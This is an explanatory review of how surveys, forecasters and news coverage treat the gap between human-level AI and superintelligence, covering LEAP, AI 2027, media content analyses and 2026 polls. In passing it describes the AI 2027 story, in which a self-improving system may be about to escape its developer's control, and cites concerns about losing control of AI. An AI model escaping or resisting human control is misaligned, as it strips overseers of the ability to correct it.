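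Economists also distinguish between progress in AI and its economic effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 61% probability to either a moderate or a rapid progress scenario by 2030. Even the moderate scenario includes AI that runs semi-autonomous laboratories and does five-day coding tasks. Yet the economists expected economic growth to stay close to its historical trend, partly because earlier inventions such as electricity took decades to raise productivity.

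In this study the public and the AI experts gave similar answers, at 59% and 62%. In the rapid scenario, AI beats all humans at many tasks and runs companies as well as a competent chief executive. The public put this scenario at 18%, AI experts at 16%, economists at 14% and superforecasters at 13%, according to a blog post by Wladawsky-Berger (2026). The public was therefore slightly more inclined than the other groups to expect extreme progress by 2030. Only months later, LEAP's public members forecast that AI would reach eight-hour software tasks in 2037, although even the moderate scenario includes five-day coding tasks. The samples were different, but it also seems unlikely that many respondents compared a scenario with its individual parts.

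### Experts are also moved by wording

Researchers' answers, like the public's, depend on how the question is worded. In all three rounds of their survey, including 2023, Grace's team found a delay of more than sixty years between the dates researchers gave for automating every task and for automating every occupation. In 2016 the dates were 2061 for tasks and 2136 for occupations, a gap of 75 years, which is more than twice the 35 years that separated the researchers from the public.

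Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differed. Before forecasting when all occupations would be automated, researchers considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named one that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have brought specific difficulties to mind. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought that "occupations" included physical work but "tasks" did not.

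Researchers' answers about AI research itself are even harder to reconcile. According to 80,000 Hours, the median researcher in 2023 gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. The combined forecast in the same survey was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at *every* task by 2027. The two figures aren't strictly contradictory, because the first is a median and the second comes from averaging whole forecasts, which gives more weight to people with very early dates. But they would lead to very different estimates of when AI would start to improve itself, and so of how long the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence might be.

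### The panel's scenario question

LEAP's first white paper, in 2025, misdescribed one of its forecasts. The institute had asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose a scenario of rapid AI progress as the best match for the world at that time. The white paper reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability experts gave to that scenario being the best match. The pseudonymous writer titotal explained the error and credited another forum member with noticing it first.

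The share of panellists an expert expects to choose the rapid scenario can differ from the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. Suppose 90% of panellists would recognise rapid progress if it happened, and 10% would choose the rapid scenario even if it didn't. An expert who gives rapid progress probability *p* should then expect a share of 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) to choose it. An expert who thinks rapid progress has a 16% chance would therefore answer about 23%. The distortion would be greater with a more divided panel.

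Nobody knows how many respondents did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. titotal suspects that many people gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, and considers it especially unlikely that the general public answered the question as written. If experts followed the wording and laypeople didn't, the two groups' figures would measure different things.

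The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the white paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, so researchers could never score a direct forecast of "rapid progress" but can count the panel's votes. The institute added that its main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that the error did not undermine the rest of the report. The proposed remedy was to ask people for their own probabilities first, then add a question about the panel for scoring.

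A commenter on the post also objected that even the slowest of the three scenarios was far too optimistic for a baseline, which the correction doesn't address. In that scenario, AI can do fairly standard household and factory tasks by the end of 2030, and some homes have robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected less progress had no scenario that matched their view, and the options may have raised their idea of a normal pace. How much this matters depends on how ambitious the slow scenario is, and forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated AI are poorly placed to judge that.

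## How news reports and public figures describe the gap

Few people read surveys of AI researchers, so most probably hear about human-level AI and superintelligence from the news and the company leaders journalists quote. Researchers study this coverage through content analysis, which means systematically coding and counting what texts contain. Nobody seems to have counted claims about how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. Several teams have counted mentions of AGI or of threats to human survival. These counts give a rough idea of how often readers could have come across the subject, but they don't measure what readers believed.

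### How often the subject comes up

Three leading American newspapers hardly mentioned the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence in the year or so before ChatGPT. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles about AI that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent, and articles that did use them tended to criticise them as unrealistic and a source of hype. The AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell similarly urged engineers to build models that meet people's needs "rather than claiming they're creating über-intelligence".

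Ninety percent of the articles focused on the present, and only five were exclusively about the future. Just over half mentioned technical shortcomings, while 9% mentioned an unforeseen or runaway risk. Five articles mentioned massive job losses, and a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Someone who relied on these newspapers would have read very little about human-level AI or superintelligence, let alone the time between them. The period ended five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the study is useful as a baseline but doesn't show what readers see now.

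*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage from the six months before ChatGPT's launch with coverage from the six months after. The study used 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. Software labelled each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning. Two people then coded samples of the danger-related sentences by hand, and the ranges in the last two rows give their separate results.

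| | Six months before launch | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles collected per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles mentioning AGI | 15 | 100 |
| Share of articles mentioning AGI | about 1.9% | about 1.9% |
| Share of articles with danger-related language | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Sampled danger sentences in which AI is the source of danger | 31–35% | 64–67.5% |
| Sampled danger sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI | 13–16% | 28–30.5% |

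Articles mentioning AGI became nearly seven times as common, but only because AI coverage as a whole grew more than sixfold. Alarm grew even faster. Much of that increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, though the share devoted to vague threats also roughly doubled. By mid-2023, readers were therefore seeing far more warnings about AI, and very few of the articles specified how capable AI would have to become first.

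The AGI count includes every article that used the term, regardless of what it said about AGI. Ryazanov and colleagues observe that the media have used "AGI" to distinguish a "futuristic theoretical superintelligence" from everyday AI. Readers may therefore have learned little about human-level AI as a separate stage, even from these 115 articles.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. Of these, 16,312 reported at least one harm. A language model summarised each harm and sorted it into a category. Existential risks, such as human extinction or loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.24% of the articles that reported harms, or under 3% of all the articles. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of the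 articles that reported harms. Outlets on the political right mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than those on the left (9.1% against 6.8%).

These figures are approximate. Allaham and colleagues compared the model's sorting of 1,060 harms with human coding and judged that it had put 14.6% of them in a plainly wrong category. Existential risk is also related to superintelligence but distinct from it. The category included wars and nuclear launches after people lose control of AI, and a badly designed system no smarter than a person could cause those.

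### News that treats AI as already general

News coverage can affect ideas about human-level AI without mentioning it. In *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen examined British news through close reading. They concluded that news outlets' choice of sources and comparisons built up the expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that can solve nearly any problem. For example, a reader who sees separate stories about AI that reads X-rays, AI that drives cars and AI that writes poems could easily imagine a single system called "AI" that does all three, even though no such system exists.

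Company publicity probably contributes to this impression. Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that nearly 60% of articles in a 2018 study of British news centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from academia.

Jonas Kaiser, who studies media at Suffolk University, makes a similar complaint about the United States in *"AI" discourse as misinformation*. He charted American coverage from November 2020 to November 2023 and found that journalists typically wrote just "AI", whether they meant a chatbot or AGI. Kaiser calls this misinformation because, he argues, decades of films have taught audiences to hear "AI" as something like AGI. That is plausible, but his chart doesn't measure what audiences pictured. If he is right, some readers will think human-level AI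 already exists, as 28% of Americans did when Public First asked them. For those readers, the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence will have already started.

Describing AI as having a mind might have a similar effect. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) draws on 18,032 articles published by 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. Of these, 1,631 were mainly about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Nguyen and Wischnewski hand-coded 2,188 sentences from those articles in which a model was the grammatical subject. They found that 45.5% of the 1,631 articles described the model as something that acts. Only 8.8% went further and described it as having mental abilities such as thinking, which is 0.8% of all 18,032.

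None of the coded sentences described a language model as having feelings, but more than 40% of Americans polled by Public First said that an AI as smart as a human would have to feel emotions. They may have taken the idea from fiction or from knowing what people are like. News could also be a source, since journalists could have written about emotional machines in other sentences, including ones about future AI.

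### Dates from company leaders

Company leaders tend to give a date for either human-level AI or superintelligence, but not both. Gizmodo's late-2025 article *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes several of them.

| Speaker | What AI will be | When |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | More intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 |
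| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AGI | Probably before the end of Donald Trump's term, in January 2029 |
| Elon Musk | More intelligent than all humans combined | 2030 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Superintelligence | "In sight" |

Readers can't work out the gap by comparing different people's dates. Together, Amodei's and Altman's predictions could even suggest that AI will surpass nearly everyone before it becomes general. Only Musk gave dates for two levels, about five years apart. But the lower level, a machine more intelligent than any single person, is already well above human level.

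### Merging the levels, joining them and keeping them apart

The same article removes the gap by treating AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. Gizmodo writes that "Superintelligence or AGI is a super-powered future AI system" that could in theory outperform human intelligence on all fronts. A reader who accepts this definition will expect one event instead of two. The definition appears just after Musk's two dates, the only place in the article where a reader might have noticed a difference between the levels. Many people in the industry use the terms nearly as loosely, so the journalist may only have been following their example.

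Other reports name two stages but don't explain why the second would follow from the first. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a Guardian story from January 2026, describes a forecaster who now expects AI systems to take longer to "code autonomously and thus speed their own development toward superintelligence". This is a fair summary of the forecaster's view, and a news story has little room for objections. But it leaves out the dispute about bottlenecks and diminishing returns, so readers don't learn how long it might take to get from autonomous coding to superintelligence, or that many researchers doubt that one leads to the other.

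Journalists often present AI in general as unstoppable. University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. All three papers presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. Magalhães argues that the air of inevitability has served the interests of large technology companies. Still, uncertainty about AI's course leaves room for a slow takeoff, or none, unlike the "thus" in the Guardian story.

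A column from The New York Times, which a Malaysian newspaper reprinted as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), keeps the stages apart. The columnist watched the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo write four milestones on a whiteboard and reported a date for each of the first three:

1. a superhuman coder in early 2027;
2. a superhuman AI researcher by the middle of 2027;
3. a superintelligent AI researcher in late 2027 or early 2028;
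4. artificial superintelligence, a "short hop" later.

The columnist disagreed with part of the forecast, doubting that superhuman coders "will automatically pick up the other skills" they would need for general intelligence. Although readers got a sequence and an approximate length, human-level AI still isn't one of the milestones, because the list starts with a machine that already beats people at programming. To work out how long AI would stay at roughly human level, readers would have to guess where on the whiteboard that level belonged.

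### AI 2027

Kokotajlo's whiteboard summarised *AI 2027*, probably the most widely read account of a rapid takeoff. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published it in April 2025 as a story based on the group's forecasts. In the story, a company called OpenBrain uses each AI system to help build the next. By late 2027 its best system makes a year's worth of research breakthroughs every week and may be about to escape the company's control.

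Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the forecasters, summarises the forecast as an intelligence explosion that passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, a gap of well under a year. In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the AI Futures Project wrote that the explosion would take about a year. It had also estimated that full superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI speeding up the research. The short gap thus depends almost entirely on that speedup. Steve Newman, a critic, objected that a single bottleneck would be enough to prevent it.

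The story reached far beyond specialists. AI Futures Project reported that within a few weeks almost a million people had visited its website and 166,000 had watched one long interview about it. By then, Kokotajlo had also appeared on The New York Times's technology podcast and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Vice President JD Vance read the story, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But visitors to the website may not have finished the story, which is long and fairly technical, and many more people must have seen only a headline or a short clip.

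Headlines were less exact about the gap than the story was. Ross Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo for The New York Times, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), had the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Douthat opened by asking how fast the AI revolution was happening and when Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, would be fully operational. Both the headline and the opening concern when or how fast a catastrophe will come, and neither mentions a level of AI that comes before it. Someone who remembered only the headline could repeat the year 2027 in a survey without having any view about the gap.

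Around the start of 2026 the group published later dates. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that the forecast for autonomous AI research had moved to the early 2030s and the one for superintelligence to about 2034. Those dates are between one and four years apart, so the group still predicted a rapid takeoff and had mostly changed when it would begin. But a reader who learns that AI is "buying humanity time" might reasonably think that the takeoff itself had become slower.

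AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that several outlets, including The Guardian and The Independent, made "substantial errors" in reporting the change. According to the post, they compared the old forecast's most likely year with a different kind of estimate from the new model. The most likely year can be well before the median, which is the year by which the total chance reaches 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman coding a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 45% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030. A journalist who took 2027 as the old forecast and 2030 as the new one would report a three-year delay even though the forecast hadn't changed.

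The outlets also attributed dates to Kokotajlo that came from the assumptions of a colleague, Eli Lifland. The group accepted some of the blame because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. The outlets were right that the group had moved its dates later. But the confusion shows how hard it would be for the public to follow a forecast of the gap, which needs two such dates and some idea of how one changes with the other.

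### The statement of October 2025

An October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence drew more than 100,000 signatures, according to Gizmodo. The signers included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers. The call concerned only superintelligence, so a person could sign it and still welcome human-level AI.

The statement's demand for a ban on superintelligence included no estimate of the gap. It didn't strictly need one, although a short gap would force governments to enforce the ban against systems still at or below human level. The Future of Life Institute's web summary of its poll left out the question about a quick step from human-level AI to superintelligence, so the publicity around the statement gave people little reason to think about that possibility.

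Gizmodo mentioned the statement in one sentence near the end of its article, long after defining "superintelligence or AGI" as one thing. Its readers could easily have concluded that Hinton and Bengio wanted to ban human-level AI too. Treating the two levels as one could change what people think a policy would prohibit, as well as when they expect AI to arrive.

### The argument over pace in 2026

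In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed deliberately lengthening the gap. It called for an international agreement, including a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the proposal, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The group also wanted AI companies to publish nearly everything about their systems except the trained models, so that outsiders could check their work.

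Earlier coverage of the group had treated the length of the gap as something to predict. The Axios report presented it as something governments could choose, with the proposal offering them one year or ten. The report never mentions human-level AI or AGI, so readers could tell that Larsen wanted the development of superintelligence to take ten times as long, but not at what point the ten years would begin.

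The argument spread to company leaders and Congress that autumn. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily, and in November Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. He didn't predict a date for superintelligence, but a pause that short makes sense only if a new model could otherwise start work on the next one almost at once. His proposal was therefore based on the assumption that each round of improvement might be short.

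Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that exists today. If that is correct, the bill treats different levels of AI as the same, as Gizmodo did, and people who support a ban on superintelligence may not realise that the bill covers products they use.

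Supporters could answer that a ban triggered only by superintelligence itself would come too late after a rapid takeoff. A law meant to act in time has to cover an earlier stage of AI, and the shorter the expected gap, the closer to today's systems it has to reach. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. That would target the step between human-level AI and superintelligence without requiring lawmakers to define either one, although they would still have to decide how much help from AI counts as AI improving itself.

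### Does the press exaggerate or neglect the prospect?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, argues that journalists exaggerate. According to Nielsen's account of this work on "AI panic", stories about possible human extinction divert attention from discrimination, inequality and AI's energy and water use. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* reports Weiss-Blatt's complaint that journalists seldom explain who pays for the warnings. It names the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried as the biggest funders of the movements behind the warnings.

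Readers of a forecast should know who paid for it, though the funding doesn't make the forecast wrong. They should also know when a company leader who predicts AGI is raising money to build it. Vicsek and colleagues found that, among the American articles from 2021 and 2022, 71% of the 52 that quoted only people with a stake in a product mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12% of the 41 that quoted no one with a stake. One possible reason is that companies talked to reporters more readily when a story was going to be favourable.

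*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes the broader charge that AGI appears "near and long-term at the same time", close enough to justify quick investment and light regulation but too far away for anyone to check the promise. The examples are weaker than the argument. They include a 2011 estimate by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and a 2025 prediction by Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, that AGI would begin to arrive in 2030. These dates are only two years apart, so the predictions barely contradict each other.

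Most news articles about AI in one study were not negative, which suggests that the press is not obsessed with killer robots. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to judge the tone and message of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. About 33% of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13–15% elsewhere. In the same North American outlets, about 41% of articles not mainly about AI were negative, so much of the negativity looks like a habit of North American journalism rather than a special fear of AI.

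People who expect superintelligence soon have the opposite complaint, that the news covers its risks too little. If they are right, existential risks should appear in far more than one in fourteen articles about AI's harms, and readers should learn how fast a takeoff could be before it happens. News organisations are poorly suited to this because they mostly report events, and a rapid takeoff might be well under way before there were many events to report. Secrecy would make it even harder to inform the public. AI Futures Project predicted in 2025 that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027, partly because companies would keep its most frightening abilities to themselves.

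Progress since then has weakened the charge of exaggeration, at least for human-level AI. In April 2025 the columnist in The Star wrote that AI tools could barely order a burrito without getting stuck and could do nothing remotely like what was forecast. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents were completing almost half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them. Reporters who dismissed AGI as hype in 2022 described the AI of their day accurately but left readers poorly prepared for what followed. This is a reason to take forecasts of human-level AI more seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about how quickly superintelligence would follow, which nobody has yet been able to observe.

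## Whether people who follow AI in the media expect different things

People who follow AI closely might expect a shorter gap between human-level AI and superintelligence than others do, because the best-known stories about superintelligence, from Hollywood films to *AI 2027*, describe a rapid takeoff. Most research on media use measures related attitudes, such as support for AI or belief that it could take over the world. Repeated polls offer a weaker test because they can show whether opinion moved after heavy coverage.

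### Cultivation theory

The American communication researcher George Gerbner developed cultivation theory in the 1960s and 1970s. According to the theory, long exposure to the same kinds of story on television gradually shapes viewers' beliefs about the real world. Television drama contained far more violence than everyday life, and Gerbner's team found that heavy viewers gave higher estimates of their own chance of encountering violence and tended to trust other people less.

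Researchers call media's effect on estimates of fact first-order cultivation and its effect on attitudes second-order cultivation. A date for human-level AI, a probability of superintelligence and the length of the gap are estimates of fact, while fear and hope are attitudes. Media could change people's estimates without changing their attitudes, or the reverse. For example, someone might learn from films to expect superintelligence within weeks of human-level AI and find the prospect thrilling.

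Fiction offers short timescales. In *Terminator 2*, the military network Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware twenty-five days later. Researchers can check viewers' beliefs about crime against police statistics, but they have no comparable data on the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. A study could show that film fans expect a shorter gap than other people do, but not which group is mistaken.

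*Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies cultivation theory to AGI. Its subtitle refers to "diverging cognitive and emotional pathways" for news and entertainment, which resembles the split between estimates and attitudes. The title and keywords include AGI but not superintelligence. A link between media use and expectations of AGI would not show whether media use affects the expected gap between AGI and superintelligence, since the expected dates for both could move together.

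### Films that people find realistic

For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. Asked what AI can do, 51% chose replacing human jobs and 19% chose taking over the world. The question did not specify whether "can" meant now or one day, and it did not mention levels of AI ability.

People who named entertainment as a source of information about AI were no more likely than others to think it could take over the world. They were more likely to think AI could replace jobs, as were people who named the news. Many respondents named several sources, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate film viewers from news readers.

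Whether people found AI on screen realistic mattered more. Of the 455 who did, 247 thought AI could replace jobs and 108 thought it could take over the world. Read literally, the study's abstract is therefore wrong to state that they were more likely to see AI as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot "than to imagine AIs taking over jobs". That contrast appears only in comparison with the 175 people who found screen AI unrealistic.

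| What AI can do | Find screen AI realistic | Find it unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| Run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| Take over the world | 24% | 19% |

Even the difference in the last row may be due to chance. The paper reports a p-value of 0.005, but the published counts give about 0.19, which means a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five if the two groups held the same view. The differences for jobs and surveillance are much harder to explain by chance.

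Among respondents who took a side, 83% of those who found screen AI realistic were optimistic about AI's future, compared with 64% of those who didn't. They were also more open to an emotional relationship with an AI (42% against 15%). Some of these differences could come from people who tend to agree with any survey statement. But viewers also rated *Black Mirror*, *Her* and *I, Robot* as the most realistic titles on the list, and most often described the portrayal of AI in each as a mix of positive and negative. Only 35% found the *Terminator* films realistic.

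*Great Expectations*, a study of social robots, concludes that "bad" fictional robots appear to elicit fears that match common science fiction plots, and that meeting real robots might reduce those fears. This finding concerns fear of machines people have never met, and has little to do with how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI.

Superintelligence came up in focus groups that Nader and colleagues held with students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin before their survey. After watching film clips, one participant argued that a real disaster would look nothing like the films. In this person's view, a superintelligent AI that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another would accidentally turn the world to ash while trying to optimise some product. The participant had evidently thought about superintelligence and rejected Hollywood's version of it, so viewers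 don't always accept what they watch.

### People choose what they follow

Surveys like this one can't show whether films shape beliefs or beliefs affect how people judge films. Someone who already thinks AI could take over the world has good reason to call a film about an AI takeover realistic. The same problem affects any comparison of people who follow AI news with people who don't.

Suppose that half of 1,000 people expect a rapid takeoff, and that AI news doesn't change anyone's expectations. Because expecting a rapid takeoff makes AI more interesting, 60% of that half follow AI news, compared with 20% of the others. Of the 400 followers, 300 (75%) expect a rapid takeoff, compared with 200 (33%) of the 600 non-followers. A survey would find a difference of 42 percentage points, which a careless reader would attribute entirely to the news.

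In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They used people's media habits in the spring to predict their support for AI in the autumn, controlling for their earlier support. People who followed technology news nearly every day were about 0.3 points more supportive in the autumn, on a scale from 0 to 4, than people who seldom followed it. Science fiction viewing on its own predicted no change.

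The link between following the news and later support varied somewhat with people's other habits. Among people who seldom watched science fiction or talked about technology, following the news was unrelated to later support. Among near-daily science fiction viewers who seldom talked about technology, each step up the four-step news scale was associated with about 0.17 points more support. Perhaps the news helped them interpret what they had watched more hopefully. But these interactions between habits explained less than an additional 1% of the variation in support, so they are weak evidence at best.

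Brewer and colleagues attribute the main result to mostly favourable coverage. During the months of their study, 55% of coverage presented AI as a source of progress and 33% as a source of danger. If they are right, the link could weaken or reverse when coverage becomes more alarming, as coverage did after ChatGPT launched. Their design also doesn't fully rule out the possibility that people's attitudes to AI affect how much they choose to read about it. Two people could give the same answers in March even though one was already warming to AI and had started reading about it for that reason.

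The first interview also included a question about what came to mind at the mention of AI. Thirteen percent of people mentioned some kind of danger and 9% some kind of progress. Only 56 people, about 3%, mentioned AI taking over or the end of the world. Those who followed technology news were more likely to mention danger and also more likely to mention progress. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, similarly describes a 2024 study in which consuming AI news could generate trust and fear at the same time. An average attitude score would not show this, because positive and negative responses can cancel out.

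All of these results concern attitudes, which are second-order effects. A person can become more supportive of AI whether they expect the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence to be one year or fifty.

### Hearing more about AI

More recent figures show that assuming a simple link between attention to AI and opinions about it can be misleading. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports two surveys by the centre. Each asked about 1,300 US adults how much they had heard, read or seen about AI and what effect it would have on the country over the next ten years. These are the answers from June and July 2026.

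| Group | Heard at least a moderate amount | Expect a negative impact |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 89% | 47% |
| Aged 30–49 | 79% | 42% |
| Aged 50–64 | 70% | 40% |
| Aged 65 and over | 69% | 30% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 53% | 54% |
| Used it up to a few times | 76% | 40% |
| Used it many times or almost daily | 91% | 29% |

Age groups that had heard more about AI were more negative, but when people were grouped by how much they used AI, the groups that had heard more were less negative. Neither pattern shows how hearing about AI affects people. Young adults differ from pensioners in many other ways, including how many years of work they have ahead. Heavy users may have become less afraid of AI by using it, or may use it because they were never afraid of it.

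The 2024 Swedish survey asked about both human-level AI and superintelligence, but it recorded self-rated knowledge of AI instead of media use. Fors Connolly and colleagues found that people who rated their knowledge highly had 2.78 times the odds of belonging to the optimistic group rather than the sceptical one, which expected little from AI. Self-rated knowledge did not clearly separate optimists from the ambivalent group, which contained most of those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence. So people who feel informed seem more likely to expect AI to matter, but not clearly more or less likely to fear it.

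People's reports of how much they have heard about AI are also unreliable. Most of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's respondents took part in both surveys, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers was 0.56 for how much they had heard about AI and 0.64 for its expected impact on the country. If all of that instability is random error, the observed correlation between hearing about AI and expected impact is only about 60% of the true one (the square root of 0.56 × 0.64), so a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.18. The real reduction is probably smaller, because some people did hear more or change their minds between the surveys. Still, when a study finds a weak link between media use and expectations, the true link may be stronger.

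### Opinion before September 2026

Polls that repeat a question can help show whether media coverage changes expectations without asking people about their media habits. If it does, answers should change after a period of heavy coverage. Americans' dates for human-level AI barely moved between Public First's 2023 and 2024 polls, despite a year of constant new products, which is some evidence against such an effect.

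Answers to Annenberg's general question also barely changed in 2026. In February and March, 42% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 39% in June and July, a difference small enough to be chance. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI went from 78% to 76%. Since people did not report hearing more about AI, the two surveys are a poor test of how heavy coverage affects expectations.

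Yet opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in the same four months. People can evidently change their minds quickly about a concrete local question while their view of AI's overall effect stays the same.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a longer period. The share of Americans who believed AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose eleven points from 2025 to 2026, to 47%. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade rose from 73% to 79%. Gallup's increase is consistent with Annenberg's flat result if most of the change came before February 2026.

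The high figure for 2023 fits the idea that alarming coverage raises concern, because it followed the rush of stories about ChatGPT. The fall by 2025 fits less well, because Pew found that many more Americans had heard a lot about AI in 2025 than in 2022. The amount of coverage can't explain both the high figure and the fall, although its tone might.

Gallup also asked about AI's present abilities, which is closer to the subject of the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of people who thought AI was worse than humans fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. For each of these tasks, the share who thought AI did about as well as a person rose, while the share who thought it did better hardly grew. Helping with homework was the only task for which that last share increased,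 from 26% to 29%.

This is a change in what people believe AI can do. Part of the public came to rate it as equal to humans at particular tasks, but not better. They may believe that the next step is hard, or they may only have been describing the products they had used. Gallup did not ask how long AI would stay at the human level. Its figures also cannot separate the influence of news from that of experience, since someone can learn that a driverless car works by riding in one as well as by reading about it.

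### The attention of September 2026

In the autumn, the loss of human control over AI became a prominent topic in the news. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) described it as a science fiction theme that was becoming a more pressing concern. Pollsters were conducting surveys at the same time.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), on a poll of 18–21 September, reports rising concern in its headline. Answers also differed by party, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considering the risks of AI very serious. If media coverage was driving concern, either it affected the two parties very differently or their views already differed widely.

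Other polls from these weeks give a level of concern but don't show how much it had changed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. The gap between this figure and Annenberg's 39% from the summer doesn't show that fear had nearly doubled, because the two polls asked different questions. Annenberg asked for a forecast of AI's overall effect and offered "equal" as an answer, while Quinnipiac asked about concern over one possible danger.

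Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys and points out that many people choose a middle answer when a pollster offers one. In a recent Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, though the strength of opinion depends on the question.

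The AP-NORC poll conducted in September asked about the speed of AI development. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and as many wanted the government to protect workers. "Too fast" is a judgement about whether society can keep up, which people can reach because of job losses alone, even though the question sounds closer to the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence.

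People can worry about human survival without expecting superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Criminals and armies could do a lot of harm with AI well below human level.

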